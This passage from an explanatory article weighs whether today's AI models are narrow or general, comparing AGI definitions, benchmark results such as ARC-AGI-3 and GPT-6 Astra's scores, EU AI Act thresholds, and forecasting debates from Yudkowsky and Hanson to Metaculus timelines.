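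Kriuk's index would make this look like a much bigger step towards generality. If building a specialist takes 50 interventions, and interventions are used in place of settings, the index rises about fourfold, from (1 − 40/50) × 0.81 = 0.16 when people set up the training to (1 − 5/50) × 0.75 = 0.68 when the system does. Yet the number of domains passed stays the same and the average score falls.

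Reducing the human work per domain could still lead to more breadth if human work is the limiting resource. The 160 interventions that people needed for four domains would be enough for the other method to attempt 32. If it passed in three quarters of them, as it did here, it would succeed in 24 domains instead of 3. The result would be 24 narrow systems if training for each new domain erased the previous one, but a single, much broader system if it kept all 24 skills. In the second case, automating the setup would have contributed to that breadth.

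## Are today's leading AI models narrow or general?

Today's leading AI models are much too broad to count as narrow AI in the way a Go program does. It is harder to say whether they are general enough to be AGI, because definitions of AGI differ and the models' abilities are very uneven. In 2026 the best of them could solve research problems in mathematics, yet several leading models miscounted the coffee mugs in a picture.

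### Where the breadth came from

In the first stage of training, a language model is trained only to predict the next word of existing text. (Strictly, it predicts "tokens", which can be parts of words.) This narrow-sounding task calls for many kinds of knowledge, because the text covers almost everything people write about.

| Text so far | Likely next word | What helps to predict it |
|---|---|---|
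| The capital of Mongolia is | Ulaanbaatar | Geography |
| 37 + 45 = | 82 | Arithmetic |
| The French word for "bread" is | pain | French |
| The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too | big | A sense of how objects fit together |

The loss formula is the same as for the cat-and-dog classifier. If the network gives "Ulaanbaatar" a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.00. If it later gives 0.80, the loss falls to 0.22. Nobody has to define a geography task or collect labelled examples for it. An AlphaZero network also learns from a single goal, but every position it sees comes from the same game.

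A model trained on varied text can do some tasks that its developers didn't specifically train it to do. In 2019 people could get rough summaries out of OpenAI's GPT-2 by adding "TL;DR:" after an article, because on the internet a summary often follows those letters. From 2020 its much larger successor, GPT-3, could often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. After "sea → mer, bread → pain, night →", the likely next word is "nuit". Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's parameters don't change, so it doesn't retain what it picked up once the prompt is gone. Developers trained later models on written instructions with good answers, and on people's ratings, so that the models would carry out a request instead of just continuing the text.

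Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that in-context learning separates these models from narrow ones. In their view, training a system on many tasks would not be enough to make it general, because engineers would still have thought of each task in advance and gathered data for it. In-context learning extends the range of tasks to "anything that can be described".

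In this setup, people chose the goal, collected the text, designed the architecture and the learning rule, wrote the instructions and decided how to judge the results. Kriuk thinks the human work has grown along with the models, and that a frontier model in 2026 needs orders of magnitude more people than a narrow model did in 2016. Kriuk gives no count, but an increase is plausible. AI agents can now do parts of this work, as *Athanor* showed, but GPT-3 and GPT-4 were broad before such agents existed.

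The broadest AI systems so far got their breadth from varied data that people collected. AlphaGo Zero produced its own data but learned only Go. This is some evidence against Wadhwa's idea that working out its own training leads a system towards general intelligence.

### The case that AGI has arrived

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect people to look back on ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023 as the first AGIs, despite their flaws. They compare these models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and unreliable by later standards. They say the models are competent at nearly any information task that people can do, as long as someone can pose it in ordinary language and it "has quantifiable performance".

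These conditions exclude manual work and tasks where nobody agrees on what a good result is, such as advising someone on a divorce. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also concede that passing a law or medical exam shows less about a model than about a person, because developers often tune the training to the kinds of questions in the exam. A person who passes can usually do a range of related things.

In *Nature* in 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his University of California San Diego colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a newer version of the case for calling today's models general. Johnson, writing for the university, describes their three tiers of evidence. The first includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third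 requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people have made. They judged that language models had reached the first two tiers.

Their best argument is that it would be odd to require a machine to know everything, master every task or have a perfect memory before calling it general, since no person meets that standard. Models make things up, but people have false memories too. On their view, if individual people have general intelligence, current language models have it as well.

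A later revision of Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, answers them with two arguments. First, adding up tests can establish general intelligence only if each test measures what it is supposed to, and many benchmarks never have. Second, a score reflects exposure to the material as well as ability. An intelligent adult may fail a question about Mongolian law because they have never read about it, while a model may answer correctly because it saw the question during training.

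Subasioglu and Subasioglu support the first argument with ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which earlier models scored in the low single digits. That evidence is out of date. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the puzzles in an annual contest whose results were published on 4 December 2026. The winning score was 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before. But the contest still supports the argument, because the teams built their systems to win it. A high score on a test of general reasoning can therefore come from a system that does little else, just as programs that could only read letters passed CAPTCHAs. The argument about exposure is weaker when the tasks are new to the model, as the best recent tests try to ensure.

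In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The AGI Society compared the model's results with tests that researchers had proposed, and noted that the field has no generally accepted test for AGI. It also warned against crediting one model with another's achievements. At about the same time, OpenAI announced that an AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger, unreleased model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it.

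GPT-6 Astra's results vary widely from test to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. The AGI Society also lists a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating work.

### Part of the way

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, uses percentage scores to place GPT-4 and GPT-5 partway to general intelligence. The scores for each of the ten domains are more informative than the totals.

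| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 received full marks in two domains and none in another. To earn points for storing memories, a system would have to, for instance, remember the gist of a story after a delay or keep following a user's correction without a reminder.

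*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging such scores, because a severe deficit in one ability usually impairs a person's functioning as a whole. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is one way to account for this. A single zero makes the result zero, so GPT-5 would drop from 57% to 0%. With one point for storing memories, it would score 49%. A measure that changes this much over one point is hard to use, but a plain average gives too little weight to severe deficits.

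The project's website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Later models have improved a lot at reasoning and using computers, so the 57% score is a poor guide to the best models at the end of 2026. Without a new assessment, nobody can say how much higher they would score.

### Still narrow, or wrongly described

Some researchers still class language models as narrow. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, report that most experts consider ChatGPT narrow, along with the voice assistants Siri and Alexa. They cite no survey, and the classification fits badly with their definition of a narrow system as one that performs "a single narrow function", because ChatGPT can translate a letter, explain a tax form and correct a computer program.

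In a more careful objection, Kriuk calls the range of tasks that large models cover "triumphant" but still classes the models as narrow, because people adapt them with prompts and further training. Kriuk adds that the models can't change their own structure. For example, a large neural network can't turn itself into a decision tree, which is a series of simple yes-or-no questions, even when a problem suits one. Kriuk concludes that making models larger has produced "broader narrow intelligence".

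This conclusion follows from Kriuk's definition of narrowness as dependence on people, but that definition is much broader than the word's usual meaning. A surgeon depends on a hospital, a team and a briefing on each patient, yet isn't a narrow intelligence. The point about prompts is also less convincing than it was, since describing a job to a current model often takes no more effort than describing it to a colleague.

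Goldfeder and colleagues reject the question. They attribute claims that AGI has arrived to confusion over the term, and give three requirements for a definition: the goal must be achievable, "general" must be meant literally, and progress must be measurable. By these standards, Legg and Hutter's definition fails the first requirement because no system with finite resources could do well in every environment. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition fails the second because it takes human abilities as the standard, and people are specialists. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which fails the third because the list of such work keeps growing.

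Their second requirement is too strict. People understand what a "general" hospital is, even though its work is limited to medicine. The third requirement, however, is a problem for the claim that AGI has arrived, as the dispute over Astra shows.

### Games without instructions

The most striking evidence of 2026 comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to experiment to learn how each game works, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. People can solve all of the games, but the leading models scored under 1% at launch.

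ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses, programs that pass the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The adapted harness uses features that the model's developer built to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations so that they fit within the model's input limit.

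| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March 2026 | Under 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is half right. The adapted harness contains no hints about any game and does no reasoning, so the model still has to work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same kind of change tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Memory therefore made a large difference to both models. But even without the adapted harness, Astra did far better than anything available in March.

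ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that Astra benefited much more from keeping its earlier thoughts than from thinking for longer. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it did. With the adapted harness, which kept those thoughts, it scored at least 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting.

The 37-point gap between Astra's standard and adapted scores reflects some human help, since OpenAI's engineers looked into the low scores and found the settings that fixed them. Astra did not solve the problem of its own forgetting, though it could have written better notes. But the engineers made one change that works for every game. Studying each game and adjusting the model to it would, by Chollet's standard, undermine the result much more. Human players also remember their own reasoning without any special arrangement. The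 adapted score therefore fairly measures what the model can do with a working memory, while the standard score better measures how well it manages without one. ARC Prize expects a future AGI to succeed with the standard harness too.

ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even after they learned to finish the games. The human standard for each level is the median number of moves among those who completed it, from a group of about 500 members of the public. With the adapted harness, Astra used fewer moves than this on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is good evidence of quick learning in the sense that matters to Chollet. It isn't conclusive under his definition, though, because he also counts what a system knew beforehand, and Astra had far more training than any person could get in a lifetime.

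The games also weaken Kriuk's argument about structure, because a neural network that can write a decision tree when it needs one doesn't have to become one. In a separate test, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others for combat and for predicting the guards' movements, and one to check its predictions against what happened.

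Success at ARC-AGI-3 is far from proof of general intelligence. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Australian Computer Society that the test covers only one part of intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive but expects it to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where a computer can check the answer. In the 2026 contest, the winning system on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness, although the two may not have played the same games. If a system built for one contest can match a model that also writes essays and proves theorems, the score doesn't measure breadth of ability.

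### Questions that most people find easy

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can cope with something new. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do simple things every time. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

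The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on repeated tries and on all the variants, and reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough. So the models could answer the questions, but not consistently.

Part of the drop comes from errors adding up. A model that is right 97% of the time, and makes its mistakes at random, will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time (0.97⁴) and 20 steps in a row right 54% of the time. An error rate that hardly matters in conversation can therefore ruin a long piece of work, unless the model corrects its mistakes.

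The test makes models look somewhat worse than they are on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong and where a failure would seem absurd. Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less there than with text, since a model that misreads a picture of mugs, for example, can't work out the right number by reasoning.

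### What is still missing?

The most common candidates are lasting learning, reliability and physical skill.

Lasting learning is the clearest gap. A person who starts a job is better at it after six months, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. It therefore starts each new conversation with the same abilities unless something outside the network supplies notes from earlier ones. Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games faster than most people, but it did so in context, without changing its parameters. SEAL did change its own parameters, but it gradually forgot earlier passages.

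Notes can substitute for some kinds of learning. A model that reads its own records before starting work can remember a client's name, past decisions and mistakes to avoid, and might earn some of the points that GPT-5 missed for storing memories. Notes work less well for skills. A person can't learn to play the violin by keeping a diary about it, and a model may likewise be unable to write down everything it needs to perform a skill such as recognising a new kind of medical image. Whether this limitation rules out AGI depends on the definition. Chen and his three co-authors say that nobody demands instant learning or perfect reliability of individual people. Steady improvement over six months, however, is an ordinary human ability.

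Reliability is a matter of degree and varies by subject. The best models are now very consistent on simple questions in text and less so on pictures. People make careless mistakes too, so models should be compared with how consistent people are on the same tasks. People's mistakes are usually easier to predict, though. For example, an employer who hires an excellent mathematician can assume that she can also count objects correctly.

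The two camps disagree most sharply about physical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave it out because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. Chen and his co-authors point out that Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech for years. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that language alone isn't enough, and cite Steve Wozniak's proposed test of making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

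The Hawking example shows that a general intelligence doesn't need working limbs, but not that it can do without understanding the physical world. Hawking had a healthy body for his first two decades and could have told an assistant how to make coffee. In a fairer test, a model would see the kitchen through a camera and give instructions to a person who did exactly as told. Success would show that the remaining problem was the robot's body. But the best models still make many mistakes with simple pictures, so success can't be taken for granted.

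### One model under ten definitions

GPT-6 Astra is a good test case because many people have argued about it. Only a few of the people who proposed the definitions have assessed it against them, so most of the verdicts below are inferences from its published results.

Morris and colleagues introduced the DeepMind grid in *Position* (2023). Aguilera Briones reports that they rated the language models of the time "Emerging AGI", the lowest general level, and placed no public system at the next level, "Competent AGI". Krakauer gives their verdict as "Competent" narrow AI, which appears to be a mistake. Astra is much stronger than those models, but the grid has no list of tasks, so nobody can show that Astra matches the median skilled adult on enough tasks to reach "Competent AGI".

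The economic definition in OpenAI's charter is just as hard to apply. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested leading models on difficult work in eleven valuable fields, including chip design, law and finance, and the best model scored 12%. The test is deliberately hard, though, and without a human score on the same tasks, 12% doesn't show that the models are worse than people.

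| Definition | Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes | It can attempt nearly any information task that someone can describe |
| Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks | Yes | Weaker models had already reached their first two tiers |
| Morris and colleagues | At least "Emerging AGI"; perhaps "Competent AGI" | Nobody has agreed on the tasks |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Grade G.3 or G.4 of five | It works in many domains, but perhaps not in most of them |
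| Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably not | An AGI needs 100%, and GPT-5 scored nothing for storing memories |
| ARC Prize, following Chollet | Not shown | It learns unfamiliar games quickly, but they are only games |
| Legg and Hutter | No verdict | Nobody can calculate the score |
| OpenAI's charter | Undecided | Nobody has tested it on most paid work |
| Kriuk | No; "broader narrow intelligence" | People still choose its settings |
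| Goldfeder and colleagues | No, and neither is anyone else | They deny that any intelligence is general |

Better results would change some of these verdicts but not others. A model that scored highly across most paid work would probably meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, and good results on a new set of memory tests could bring a model much closer to meeting Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. No score would persuade Goldfeder and colleagues, because they object to the word "general" itself.

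### Where the line has legal effect

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its threshold for generality far below AGI. It defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different products. The definition applies regardless of how the developer sells the model, but it excludes models used only for research or prototypes before they go on the market.

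"Significant generality" is vague, so the EU has added rough numerical guides. An explanatory passage in the Act mentions models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, such as next-word prediction. The criteria in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines are instead more than 10²³ computing operations in training and the ability to generate language or turn text into images or video.

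A company that offers such a model in the EU has to document how it works, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The company must then also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

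AlphaZero's chess network would not meet the Act's definition however much computing power went into it, and neither would RCN. GPT-4 and Astra clearly do. The definition doesn't depend on whether a model performs as well as people, remembers what it did the day before or helped set up its own training. A program that designed its entire training but learned only chess would still not meet it, and a language model doesn't need to have made any of its own training decisions to qualify.

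Counting operations is easier than measuring breadth, but it is only a proxy. As training methods become more efficient, developers will be able to build equally broad models with less computation, and some of these models may take fewer than 10²³ operations to train. Regulators would then have to return to the definition itself and decide what counts as a wide range of tasks.

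## What does success in one domain tell forecasters about general AI?

Success in one domain is usually weak evidence that general AI is near, because it would often have happened even if general AI were far away. It is strong evidence only if it would have been surprising in that case. In October 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson disagreed about how surprising AlphaGo Zero was.

### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

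Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had been arguing since 2008 about "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson thought this unlikely because he expected broadly capable AI to need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts. He expected companies across the economy to develop and share these, so that no single team would get very far ahead.

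Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that AlphaGo Zero was evidence against the view that progress towards general AI would be slow and piecemeal. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and AlphaGo Zero played better without using any of it. Its design was simpler than its predecessor's, and one laboratory had built it without buying in Go components. In about two years, computers had gone from being no threat to professionals to being far better than them. Yudkowsky granted that the program "clearly isn't a general AI", but he thought progress in Go would have looked different if slow, piecemeal progress towards general AI were to be expected.

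Hanson replied that programmers have long had simple, general tools with superhuman abilities. Computers sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data, makes superhuman predictions, but neither brought AGI close. Programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, and Hanson expected that software able to do most of an economy's mental work would also need them. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more tool and doubted that it was close to the last one needed.

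Hanson's main evidence was the complexity of the human brain, and he said broad artificial systems would provide more once they existed. In another exchange about Go, he had asked for a dataset of software projects to test whether some kinds of AI program really combined unusually wide uses with unusually large single advances. A reader who leaned towards Hanson's view said he would shift towards the opposing one if AI systems kept gaining abilities over the years without becoming more complex.

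Yudkowsky said Hanson might have to fall back on the assumption that the real world is full of facts that people learned slowly and that an AI could not learn quickly, however good its architecture. He wanted people to write this assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

### How far should a forecaster move?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, shows what they disagreed about. Take the hypothesis that a few simple, general methods will be enough for broad AI. After a new result, a forecaster should calculate:

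new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Neither man gave figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a forecaster initially gives the hypothesis a 20% probability, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25.

| | Closer to Hanson | Closer to Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
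| Chance of a result like AlphaGo Zero if the hypothesis is true | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of it if the hypothesis is false | 50% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.2 | 3 |
| New odds | 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30 | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 |
| New probability | 23% | 43% |

The two columns differ only in how likely AlphaGo Zero would be in a world where broad AI needs many parts. Hanson thought such a world would produce a powerful simple tool every so often, as ours already had. Yudkowsky thought it would seldom produce one like AlphaGo Zero.

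Some readers complained that Hanson was treating the result as no evidence at all. He answered with a comparison to terrorism. A big attack is evidence that attacks are becoming worse, but each day without one is slight evidence of the opposite, so the whole record may leave the estimate unchanged. The same can happen with AI. If the chance of a big new tool in any year is 12% when the hypothesis is true and 10% when it is false, a year with such a tool multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by 1.2. A year without one multiplies them by 0.88 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.978, so eight of those years almost exactly cancel one year with a new tool.

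Hanson's comparison works only if big tools remain rare. Several in a few years would raise the estimate, and AlphaZero and MuZero quickly followed AlphaGo Zero. But a forecaster can't just multiply the odds by 3 for each program, which would raise the probability from 20% to 87% after three. All three came from one company and used much the same method, so once AlphaGo Zero had worked, it was not very surprising that a close relative could learn chess.

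### Was AlphaGo ahead of the trend?

How much a result should surprise people also depends on what they should have expected beforehand. Brundage examined this question for the original AlphaGo in March 2016, after it had beaten the European champion Fan Hui. Press reports often said that experts had thought such a victory was ten years away. Rémi Coulom, who designed the Go program Crazy Stone, had thought so. But in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was only one year off.

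Much of AlphaGo's jump also came from hardware. A version with one graphics chip was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs, while the largest version used 280. Across the versions DeepMind tested, extra hardware alone raised the Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000. A player 800 points ahead should score about 99% of the points in a match. DeepMind also had a team of 15 to 20 people, while Facebook's rival program had one or two. Brundage concluded that forecasters should adjust for computing power, data and effort before they treat a result as a leap, and should separately track what small and large projects can do.

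This lowers the likelihood ratio. A rich company can buy 280 chips whether or not simple methods are enough for broad AI, so the part of the jump explained by money is little evidence for or against the hypothesis. The reduction is smaller for AlphaGo Zero, which played on four specialised chips and used no human games, although training it took far more computation than playing did.

Brundage also inferred that the range of human skill might be quite narrow and that a program could cross it quickly, because hardware alone had taken AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. He had seen the same in Atari games, where programs were close to human level only briefly, around 2014 and 2015. A forecaster who waits for a system to reach human level at a task may therefore get very little warning before it is far better than people. But fast progress within one task doesn't show how many other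 tasks will follow.

### The monkey and the moon

Melanie Mitchell thinks forecasters make a more basic mistake when they assume that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. This is the first of four fallacies behind overconfident predictions that she lists in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), which summarises a talk she gave on the subject, describes it as the belief that progress in one domain is ultimately progress towards AI that works in every domain.

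The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that success in one domain is a step towards general AI. Mitchell repeats an analogy from Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey is closer to the moon, but better climbing can't get it there. Dreyfus and Mitchell think the obstacle that better narrow systems can't overcome is common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing it.

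The field's history also supports Mitchell's view. In 1960 Herbert Simon, whose General Problem Solver had been one of the field's early successes, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists, raised similar hopes in the 1980s. They failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists had been relying on common sense that they never wrote down.

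Mitchell adds that people judge difficulty by what is hard for them. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", but Mitchell, following Gary Marcus, points out that charades is far harder for a computer. Success at a task that is hard for people but comparatively easy for machines should change a forecaster's expectations about general AI less than the headlines suggest.

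The analogy is a good warning, but forecasters can't use it to distinguish successes that lead towards general AI from those that don't. Mitchell lists GPT-3 with Deep Blue and IBM's quiz program Watson as systems that people had hailed as first steps, yet GPT-3 does now look like a step towards much broader systems. Unlike the other two, it could already attempt many kinds of task. Success across several unrelated tasks is better evidence about generality than a higher score in one, and forecasters could have known that in 2021.

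### What followed

Broad AI systems came mainly from language models, which learned from human writing, and only later drew on the research that produced game-playing systems. This history partly supports each side of the 2017 dispute.

Yudkowsky was largely right about architecture. One general type of network, trained on one simple goal, learned translation, programming, law and much else without a separate component for each. Within months of training, these models also absorbed a large share of what people had written down over centuries. That is strong evidence against the assumption he had told people to watch. But he had also written that "our accumulated skills are crap", and language models turned out to learn mainly from those skills. AlphaGo Zero could do without them because it had the rules of Go, but medicine and French have no equivalent.

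Hanson was closer to right on two other points. No team has left the rest far behind. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, puts the best Chinese models about four months behind the leading American ones on a combined index of benchmarks, though the forecasters suspect the real gap is larger. Today's systems also rely on more than one tool. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four drivers of recent progress: training on text, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and the software that turns a model into an agent. Hanson had far more than four tools in mind, but AlphaGo Zero's method alone would not have been enough.

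Reinforcement learning helped, but at first less dramatically than some people expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen a reasonable case that scaling it up would bring very fast progress in 2025, especially in programming, where a computer can check the answers. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. That length had historically doubled about every 210 days, and in 2025 it was doubling about every 135. Greenblatt considered this a moderate speed-up, not a very large jump, and revised his forecast accordingly.

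Wadhwa wrote that general AI might arrive "sooner than we expected". That forecast has held up well, since most predictions from the following years were too slow. But his reasoning would have led a forecaster in 2017 to watch the wrong systems, because today's broad systems did not grow out of ones that worked out their own training.

### Who has been right lately?

Todd compared forecasts of AI progress with 18 months of results up to October 2026. Nearly everyone had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

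Forecasters' biggest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

But Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on total output or employment by now. The lack of a large effect fits Hanson's view that skill in one domain carries over slowly to an economy of thousands of different jobs. It may also just mean that companies take time to adopt new tools, so it is weaker evidence about the models' breadth than it looks.

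### The definition moves the date

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades partly because forecasters are predicting different things. The forecasting site Metaculus asks two versions of the question. The easier version, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires a single system that can do several things an ordinary graduate finds easy. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives two examples, the mathematics part of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder version, according to Longterm Wiki, requires a very demanding conversation test, high scores on academic and programming benchmarks, and enough skill with robots to assemble a model Ferrari.

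In the second half of 2026, the median forecast was September 2027 for the easier question and November 2030 for the harder one. A year earlier, the medians were October 2027 and June 2033. The gap shrank from nearly six years to about three, almost entirely because the forecast for the harder question moved earlier.

In early 2020, the median for the easier forecast was 2050. It fell to October 2042 and then, about a year after that, to January 2026. That date has passed and the median is now later, although AI has improved greatly. Models can now do school mathematics easily, so the delay probably comes from details such as requiring one system to do everything and needing somebody to run the tests.

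The heads of Google DeepMind show the same effect on a smaller scale. Its co-founder Shane Legg said on 25 November 2026 that the chance of "Minimal AGI", a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can, before 2028 was over 50%, and provisionally put it at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Mitchell had included Legg among the optimists because Legg predicted in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. That was remarkably close for such an early forecast, on the easier definitions.

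Demis Hassabis, his co-founder, wants a system with all the abilities of the human mind and expects it in two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which an AI that knows only what people knew in 1911 has to come up with general relativity. Very few people would pass, so the test requires more than the abilities of an ordinary person. In June 2026 he was still saying three to five years, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). The later end of his estimate thus moved from mid-2031 to late 2029 in four months. He runs a company that benefits from the belief that AGI is close, though by Todd's reckoning company leaders' predictions have recently been only a little too early.

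The latest dates come from the most demanding definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines an AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked panelists when most of them would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it does.

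These experts gave general AI an 80% chance of ever arriving and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, which makes the overall chance by 2050 roughly 40%. On the same condition, they gave a 75% chance of arrival before 2065, or 60% overall. A rough interpolation puts the overall chance at 50% in about 2057.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier question | One system that passes a few student-level tests and plays one video game | Median September 2027 |
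| Legg | A system with the mental abilities of a typical person | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | A system with all human mental abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Metaculus, harder question | Conversation, exams, programming and robotics | Median November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Better than top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at a limited cost | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

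Definitions explain only part of the spread in forecasts. The forecasters also differ, and the institute's panel answered in April and May 2026, before that autumn's results in mathematics. The panel also has a record of underestimating the pace of progress. Its experts expected the longest software task that AI could do with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but a model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

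The effect of wording is clearer within a single group of people. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. For the full automation of all occupations, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, so at least one of the answers must be badly wrong. In the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, a sceptic cited only the later date as the experts' opinion.

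### When the domain is AI research

Go programs can't build better AI, so their success could only be a sign of progress in other domains. An AI that succeeds at AI research could also cause that progress. The AI Futures Project therefore forecasts a series of milestones, starting with an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone is AGI, which the group defines as an AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

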